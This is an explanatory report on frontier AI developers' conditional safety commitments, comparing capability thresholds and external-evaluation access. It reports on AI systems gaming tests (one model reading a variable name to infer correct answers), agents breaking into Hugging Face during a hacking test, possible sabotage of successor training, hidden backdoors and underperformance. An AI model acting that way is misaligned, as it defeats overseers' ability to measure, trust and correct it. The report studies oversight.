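# Conditional commitments by frontier AI developers to independent evaluation and security standards before release

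## What a conditional commitment is and how the practice began

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Since 2023 they have made public promises about what they will do before releasing a very capable new model. These promises often include having outsiders test the model and protecting it against theft. Many apply only if a condition is met, for instance if a model is found to be able to help a novice build a biological weapon. Such a promise is a conditional commitment, and how far it binds the company depends on details that are easy to miss.

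Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, its own assessment of the danger its models pose, with sensitive passages cut. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes a conditional commitment to a full review by at least one outside body "anytime a Risk Report covers highly capable models and is significantly redacted". This version took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2, 2026.

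### The five parts of a commitment

Like any conditional commitment, this promise has five parts: the condition that triggers it, the action the company must then take, the consequence if the company does not act, the exceptions, and who checks that the promise is kept.

A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research, which can happen in two ways. Either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. The second requires Anthropic to see or expect capabilities improving at twice the previous rate, to find it plausible that automation is a substantial cause, and to think the trend is likely to speed up further. At twice the rate, one year brings as much progress as two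 years did before. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, so a year at twice the rate would bring a gain of nine times nine, or 81-fold.

The other half of the condition is whether the report is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. Anthropic's chief executive can make that finding, as can its board, its Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee who runs the policy) or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body Anthropic created to hold it to its public mission). The company and its own governing bodies therefore decide both halves of the condition.

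It is hard to say whether the first half now holds. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing of November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold. It was judging by the models it expected to build and by how fast its work was advancing in general, not by anything it had seen its current models do. A day earlier, in the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, and called that judgment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the promised outside review is due when a report covers a *model* that meets the threshold, and Anthropic has declared the threshold met on other grounds, so one could argue either way about whether the next Risk Report requires review.

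The action is specific by the standards of the field. Anthropic must give the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree, what would reduce the risk, and whether the cuts were justified. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did similar work with access to private data shortly before the filing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But it thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time", and so doubted the finding that determines whether outside review is compulsory.

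The consequence could be a delay or a release restricted to vetted users, but Anthropic's review clause requires neither, though a damning review would embarrass the company. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a separate schedule rather than with each release, so a model may be on sale well before any reviewer sees the analysis of it.

Anthropic may withhold information from the reviewers only if the law forbids sharing it or if withholding it is necessary to preserve the company's legal rights, not merely because the information is sensitive. A larger exception is that Anthropic can change the commitment itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company need not publish the new text before the day it takes effect. Version 3.4 is the ninth version since September 2023.

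About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The third party can confirm that a required review took place, but the policy puts substantive questions outside its focus, such as whether Anthropic was right to classify a model as less than highly capable. Employees can also apply some pressure, since at least 200 of them see the full report and can object if they think the public version is misleading.

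Anthropic's condition depends mainly on what a model can do. In an if-then commitment like this, the developer puts safeguard Y in place if the model has capability X. The level of ability that triggers the commitment is called a capability threshold. Commitments that depend on rivals are called competitor-contingent commitments. In an appendix to the same policy, for example, Anthropic commits to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. This clause appears to combine both kinds of condition.

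### Why testing and security belong together

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Release, or public deployment, means making a model available outside the company. Usually the weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers send questions to those servers and get answers back, but some developers publish the weights. Before release, the company's own staff often use the model for a period, for instance to write code or run experiments, which is called internal deployment.

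Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of a model before release. Testers try to find out the most dangerous things the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Developers mostly safeguard a model by training it to refuse harmful requests and by running separate filters on what users ask and what the model replies.

Refusal training and filters both depend on the developer controlling the copy in use. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, wrote in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the refusal training. He cites experiments in which researchers did this cheaply to Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. The filters are even less of an obstacle, since a thief has no reason to run them. Even if an evaluator correctly finds that a product withstands every attempt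 to misuse it, that finding does not hold for a stolen copy.

Another reason is that an evaluation can wait until shortly before release, while the weights need protection as soon as they exist, including the months when only staff use the model. Evaluation also helps security, because strong protection is expensive and a developer needs to measure what its models can do to know which of them warrant it.

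Developers sometimes delay work on a model for security or reliability reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to tighten security around the weights and partly to make the model's behaviour more reliable. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the decision as proactive and not a response to any incident. A company can take such steps without having promised them, but a commitment lets outsiders know beforehand what to expect and object if it does not happen.

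### Why a developer would promise in advance

Karnofsky's primer gives the fullest early argument for making commitments before the danger arrives, and works through one imagined commitment in detail. The commitment covers models that could serve as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. A model meets this threshold if talking with it would give a malicious person a substantial chance (Karnofsky suggests more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person is assumed to have a college education, no special expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer may deploy such a model only in ways that reliably keep even a determined user from getting this advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get the weights. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that in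 practice this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

The argument for making such a promise early is that people can sign it without agreeing on when, or whether, models of this kind will exist. Those who expect the models within a few years expect the promise to produce safeguards soon, while those who doubt the models will ever exist expect it to require little more than some testing.

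Committing early also helps companies plan. Safeguards take time to build, and a company that expects the capability in a certain number of years can work backwards from that date to decide when to hire. It also helps testers, who then know which question they need to answer. Karnofsky hoped that companies would try different methods on themselves, so that regulators could later adopt the ones that proved workable. If developers could build powerful models only with strong safeguards, they would also have to compete on safeguards.

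Karnofsky acknowledged in the primer that no test can fully rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, since different prompting, further training or better tools might bring it out. He proposed that developers leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest the ability is near, without waiting for proof that the model has it. He also wrote that voluntary promises should not be expected to stop companies racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he thought regulation and outside auditors would eventually be needed.

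Conditional commitments may also give the lead to the least careful developers, if careful ones stop and others do not. Karnofsky's answer was an escape clause, which lets a company drop the commitment when a developer that does not share it is close to building something more capable. The clause is reasonable, but it makes the commitment depend on competitors and lets a company out of it exactly when commercial pressure is greatest.

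In 2024 Karnofsky wrote that even the best models seemed far from any of the proposed thresholds, and that regulation might follow in "as soon as two or so years". A little over two years later, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated research had been met. Developers therefore had little time to practise with these commitments before a threshold was declared met, although automated research is a different capability from the one in the worked example.

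### From the White House to Seoul

The first joint promises, which covered both testing and security, came on July 21, 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the September 2023 version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming" of their models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. They agree to draw on independent experts for all major public releases within scope. They also promise to invest in safeguards against hackers and disloyal insiders "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights".

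The definition of scope contained a condition of sorts. The July text covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", but by September the comparison was with the company's own most advanced model. A company that trails the field could release one model after another under the July wording without taking on any obligations. The later wording commits it to outside testing each time it surpasses its own best model.

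Neither version made release depend on the test results, so a company could commission the tests, get alarming results and release the model anyway without breaking its commitment. Ee and O'Brien noted at the time, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release. The companies also had not said whether outside experts would test the final version of a model or an earlier one that might still change.

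On September 19, 2023, Anthropic issued the first frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. METR had introduced the concept earlier that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public promise that the company would train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe only if it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. This was the first time a published threshold was tied to a pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks by mid-2024.

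Governments then tried to get more developers to adopt the practice. At a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the same set of promises. The signatories included the large American companies, Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

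In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, the companies' strongest commitment is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", and judges for itself whether a model has reached them.

The language on outside testing is much softer. Risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators or governments. The text doesn't define when an external evaluation is appropriate, so a company that arranges none can maintain that none was needed. In a later paragraph, the companies agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks. Measured against the five parts, the pledge not to deploy has a condition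 and a heavy consequence but no outside check, while the clause on external evaluation barely has a condition.

By March 2025 four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. Eleven contained measures to secure model weights, but only eight set conditions for halting deployment, and seven for halting development. Cohere and xAI had both signed at Seoul, but METR listed neither among the companies whose frameworks had either kind of halting condition.

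GovAI notes that these documents have since served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic, which began the practice, loosened its original promise in a February 2026 rewrite that separated what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that a developer that pauses alone may let the least careful developers set the pace. But it has gone further on outside access. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's, and has begun working with them.

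## The conditions that trigger a commitment

A capability threshold usually describes, in words, something dangerous that a model can do or help a person do. The developer chooses relevant tests, runs them, and decides whether the model fits the description. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 contained capability thresholds. xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks to assess their models, but most of the others did not.

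### What the thresholds describe

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds. The first covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a potentially catastrophic weapon. Anthropic already runs the safeguards it plans for this level, including filters and access controls.

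For novel weapons, the policy's threshold is based on a more capable user, such as a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. To develop a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19, this team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist throughout the project. Anthropic reworded this threshold on May 26, 2026, to match the threat more closely.

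The third threshold covers misaligned systems, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, in high-stakes settings. A system crosses it if it could plausibly commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The system needs only a moderate ability to act alone and deceive people, but people must also rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could therefore cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access. Anthropic expects the danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

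The fourth threshold covers automated research in fields where sudden progress could disrupt international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research, which is easier to assess and could quickly lead to the other dangers.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind classify dangerous capabilities differently. The latest version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (Version 2, April 15, 2025) has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could open an unprecedented route. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (Version 3.1, April 17, 2026) has Critical Capability Levels for severe harm. This version added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but less than severe.

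| Danger | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, Version 2 | Google DeepMind, Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | High: meaningful help to novices | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Novel weapons | Replaces a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a threat without human help | No separate level |
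| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or attacks hardened targets in new ways given only a general goal | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Replaces all research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubles the pace of progress | High and Critical levels for "AI self-improvement" | One level for substantially faster progress, another for full automation of any Google team that works on AI capabilities |
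| Misaligned systems | Could plausibly commit catastrophic sabotage in its current role | No separate category | Tracked level: stealthy and aware enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control |

The frameworks differ most on cyberattacks. OpenAI's first model to reach any Critical level did so for its hacking ability, which is not among Anthropic's four thresholds. The same ability can therefore trigger heavy duties under one company's framework and none under another's.

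The frameworks also differ in what they compare a model with. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because each new model adds little to what is already on the market, so a developer that compared its models with their latest rivals might never find that one had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind considers rival models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

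### The test for automated research

Of Anthropic's thresholds, only the fourth makes outside review of a Risk Report compulsory. Its first test is whether models could replace the research staff at up to five times the cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models would meet this test by doing all of the staff's work for $5 billion, but not by doing nine-tenths of it for almost nothing, even if they made the remaining staff far more productive. The second test, which is met if the pace of progress doubles, can cover such partial automation.

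Progress in AI compounds, so doubling its pace squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, which makes effective computing power grow ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold. Doubling the gain to 18-fold would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace (log 18 ÷ log 9). The test is even harder to meet for a company whose supply of chips does not speed up. If its computing power still only tripled, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of efficiency gains in one. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress.

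The pace must be double both the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic reached this wording after several attempts. In February 2026 the policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which Anthropic later admitted could mean doubling either the growth of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. It chose the first meaning in April. The question then arose whether the threshold would be met if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but overall progress was steady or slowing.

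The threshold is meant to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the creation of better AI, and Anthropic concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, a doubling of the pace by AI does not count if other factors cancel it out. Suppose that a chip shortage would have cut progress from ninefold to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace compared with a world without it (3 × 3 = 9), but there would be no visible acceleration. Anthropic reasoned that other factors might keep cancelling out the help from AI, so the trend could continue rather than accelerate.

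The revision makes sense if the danger is runaway acceleration. It also adds a comparison with observed history, which outsiders can check more easily than a guess about a world without AI tools. But a company could depend on AI for most of its research progress without crossing the revised threshold, and people might then struggle to check work they no longer do themselves. The threshold for misaligned systems covers part of that danger, but crossing it does not make outside review compulsory.

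Google DeepMind splits the two tests into separate levels. A model reaches the lower level when Google has used it to accelerate AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A model therefore cannot reach this level until the acceleration has happened, whereas Anthropic can act on what it expects. A model reaches the higher level when it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost as the people. Other things being equal, a model would reach Anthropic's threshold earlier because it allows up to five times the human cost, although that threshold applies to the whole research staff at once.

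### From test scores to a declaration

In its most recent threshold decisions, OpenAI used test scores to help judge whether a model had reached a given capability level. For the High level in biology, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with an "indicative threshold". For three tests, the threshold is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

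| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts every refusal as a correct answer to give an upper bound. OpenAI makes this adjustment because it trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal is little evidence of whether the model knows the answer. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra's raw score is well below the threshold, but its adjusted score is well above it. With three of the four tests above their thresholds, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution, and added that further laboratory studies might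 change that decision. Two of the four tests may also be saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that the scores no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones.

The tests for the Critical level in biology are even less direct. In one, the model predicts how mutations affect a well-studied human protein, and OpenAI treats this task as a stand-in for the skills needed to design a pathogen. OpenAI set the thresholds for its three newest tests with help from a survey of 14 outside experts, and wrote of each that choosing a threshold "is difficult". Astra fell short on all four Critical tests. OpenAI retired an older test after some versions of the model used the name of a variable in the test software to work out how many answers were correct.

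In cybersecurity the evidence was stronger but mixed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of the flaws from training. It therefore built a version with flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. On that version, Astra clearly outperformed its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's own experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system without giving it any ideas. The model broke into a test build of the browser after 29 hours and into the official version 12 hours later, and needed less than 12 hours for the operating system.

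Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model solved 86 of 226 hard challenges, while its predecessor solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and OpenAI's own hardened targets were few. OpenAI could therefore have argued that Astra did not yet meet the threshold, whose definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". It declared the threshold crossed, to its own considerable disadvantage, which suggests that a vague definition can also lead a company to the more cautious answer.

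In all three frameworks, the declaration comes from inside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the risk assessment in each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report afterwards, and their approval is required only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group approves the descriptions of harm on which the thresholds are based, according to the framework text quoted by METR. At Google DeepMind, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company consults outside experts "as needed" and acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

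### When the duty falls due

A threshold can trigger duties during training, when staff begin to use the model, at release, or on a fixed schedule. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with High capability requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A model with Critical capability requires safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.

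OpenAI had to act on the stricter rule in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet new security requirements. It also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, such as running code; previously it had monitored only some training and internal use. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. On August 18 many workloads were still on hold. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI released Astra two days later.

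The threshold was only one reason for the delays. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents, during a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident. But OpenAI imposed the extra monitoring on August 7 because of the suspected crossing, almost four weeks before release. A commitment that applied only at release would not have required any action during that period.

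Google DeepMind ties its main assessment to the first release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the company believes the added capability could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. For misuse, a model that reaches a threshold needs safeguards on its use before release, but not for internal deployment. For automated research and misalignment, Google DeepMind also requires these safeguards for "high-risk" internal deployment, but not for further development.

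Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication and covers every released model. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

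Since a lot can happen in six months, Anthropic also promises an analysis between reports in two situations:

- when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed
- within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all such models

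Anthropic compares a new model with those it has already analysed, so it cannot avoid the duty by releasing a series of small improvements without analysing any of them. But the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, not when staff start using the model. The analysis can also appear in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, and only full Risk Reports require outside review.

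A fixed schedule also offers less protection as progress speeds up. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold gain in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements after training. At the ninefold yearly pace in Anthropic's example, a fourfold gain takes about seven and a half months. At the doubled pace it takes less than four, so that rule would have required assessments sooner as progress accelerated. Under the current schedule, models could improve ninefold between two Risk Reports, and only the duty to publish between reports would require an earlier analysis.

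Frequent assessment also has drawbacks. Anthropic originally promised an assessment every three months, and in 2024 it admitted that it had finished one three days late because its staff wanted more time to draw out the model's abilities. It found that the short interval led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

### Letting the developer decide

The main weakness of these thresholds is that the company bound by the promise also decides whether it applies. Crossing a threshold brings expense and delay, and words such as "significantly", "substantially" and "plausible" are vague enough to let the company decide that it hasn't crossed one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, argues that the framework specifies so little about tests, or about how sure the company must be, that it "isn't much of a commitment". Anthropic concedes in its own policy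 that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment looks like, and suggests that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to show that their models are safe and whether they have succeeded.

Developers reply that a fixed test soon goes out of date. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, relied on evaluations specified in advance, and the company dropped them in October 2024. It explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or flag a model well before it was dangerous. Its best tests also changed so often that asking the board to approve each one in advance was impractical. Earlier that year, Anthropic had replaced the tasks in one evaluation with better ones, then noticed that its policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first.

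OpenAI's experience supports this reply. Before Astra's release, the company retired the tests it had used to detect High capability in cybersecurity because models had become too good at them. A promise tied to those scores would have been easy to check but could not have distinguished High from Critical capability. Legal triggers based on computing power or revenue are also easy to check, but neither measures what a model can do.

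Tests must change, but an outside body, rather than the developer alone, could choose the new ones or interpret the results. When a company changes a threshold by itself, outsiders have trouble telling a correction from a retreat. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would no longer automatically require stricter safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation. It had concluded that the level of ability it first had in mind was not dangerous enough. That conclusion may well have been right, but it came from the company that had made the commitment.

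A framework can limit this discretion without fixing the tests by specifying what happens when the company is unsure. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, but it may respond to an alert by moving the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. Anthropic's 2024 policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, so the company could not assume this when it was unsure. By February 2026 Anthropic found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out its threshold for AI research with confidence, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model without waiting to settle the question.

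Unlike the 2024 wording, the current policy can make outside review compulsory only if Anthropic firmly concludes that a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic's verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November was uncertain, so it did not make review compulsory. Under the 2024 wording, Anthropic would have had to make the case that the model was far enough below the threshold.

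## What an independent evaluation needs before a release

If the developer alone decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, outsiders have to take its word for it. An independent evaluation can change that, but only if the evaluator gets the right model, enough time and permission to publish. METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on June 26, is a useful example because OpenAI gave METR a good deal of access and the main measurement still failed.

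### Agreeing on the question and the terms

An evaluator first has to choose which claim to test. METR focused on whether GPT-5.6 Sol could automate AI research. It mostly measured what the model could do rather than how it tended to behave, because it thought limited ability was still the more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control. Its result therefore doesn't show whether the model could help someone make a weapon. If an evaluator leaves the scope vague, readers can easily mistake a finding about one danger for a verdict on the whole model.

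METR (2026) described the scope more fully in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22. It asked whether the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR said it was not checking compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assessing whether the model was aligned.

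The evaluator and the developer then need a contract that sets how long the evaluator has, what it must keep secret and who approves the text. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. The two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An evaluator without a firm right to publish may be unable to tell anyone about an alarming finding.

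The best time to settle these terms is before training. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that companies disclose at that point which outside evaluators they have hired, what support those evaluators will get and how many weeks they will have. The evaluators could then prepare their tests in advance, and outsiders could later compare the plan with what happened.

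A developer may also choose not to involve a particular evaluator, since testing by bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is voluntary. Anthropic bypassed AISI for the first time with Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, but only for the model's effect on AI research, so this could not replace a government test of the model's hacking ability.

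### What each kind of access allows an evaluator to conclude

OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about key claims.

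Each kind of access helps rule out a different explanation for a reassuring result. An evaluator who can only send ordinary queries may not know whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability, refused, or was blocked by a filter. OpenAI runs GPT-5.6 Sol with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. A test of that product provides evidence about the safeguards, but it could badly underestimate what the model can do without them.

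| Access | What the evaluator can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | How the product responds to the attempts made | Whether a failure reflects inability, a refusal or a filter |
| Version without safeguards | Roughly what a thief, or a user who got past the safeguards, could do | Abilities that better prompts or more training would bring out |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model refused, misunderstood, cheated or suspected a test | Whether the text reflects everything that led to the answer |
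| Fine-tuning, meaning further training on the evaluator's own data | A more reliable upper limit on the model's ability | Abilities that this particular training does not bring out |
| Training information | Which dangerous subjects the model may have learned | How well it can use what it learned |
| The model's internal activity | Whether there are signs of hidden abilities or deliberate underperformance | How far to trust the interpretation of those signs |
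| Internal logs and incident reports | How the model behaves in real work at the company | Incidents that the company missed or did not share |
| Staff interviews | How the company uses the model and why it trusts its own tests | Whether the staff's impressions are accurate |

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) group the access an evaluator can be given into three levels. At the lowest, AL1, the evaluator can query the model with and without safeguards, read its reasoning, and get basic information about its training. AL2 adds fine-tuning, the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and a detailed description of the developer's own tests. AL3 adds a full view of the model's internal activity and the developer's complete test reports.

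They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and possibly AL3 for step-changes or cases in which the decision to release depends on the result. A promise not to release a dangerous model makes release depend on such results, so it might call for AL3. Yet when they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full access to the internals of a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private). They considered AL2 clearly within reach.

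One kind of access can't always make up for the lack of another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves, is very hard to find with queries alone, even for an evaluator who has seen all the training data. Visible reasoning may also become less useful. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026), based on its pre-deployment testing, that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

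Interviews with a developer's staff matter more once models have saturated the tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated by February 2026, so the company based its finding about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. To check such a finding, an evaluator would need to ask those people what they had seen the model do and how they had understood the question, since running more queries would not help.

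All three access levels assume at least 20 business days, the figure that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives for most evaluations. In 2025, AISI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5 and did not publish how long it had with GPT-5.6 Sol. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators given three weeks or less will find mainly obvious problems, because they usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, likewise concludes that METR, Apollo Research and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lack the time and access they need for rigorous testing.

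Developers have sometimes given evaluators deeper access for tests of safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters to attack, along with details of how the safeguards work, known weaknesses and the scores the filters assign. This helped both find weaknesses more accurately. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that CAISI now has testing agreements with five developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

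### Keeping the model, the tests and outsiders safe

Deeper access creates risks for the developer. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learn how to defeat them, and a leak of that knowledge would help attackers. An evaluator that works for several developers could also carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods common in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, activity logs and supervised reading rooms. Evaluators can also do much of the deeper work through an interface, so the weights never leave the developer's servers. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), by the British security think tank RUSI, sets out the risks of different types of access in a matrix, along with ways to reduce them.

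Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in the next model's training data, and a high score would then prove little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) therefore argues that both sides need protection. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's pilot of a technical solution, which used a cryptographically secure environment. Such tools were still cumbersome at the start of 2026. Secure enclaves, for instance, required all parties to be online at the same time.

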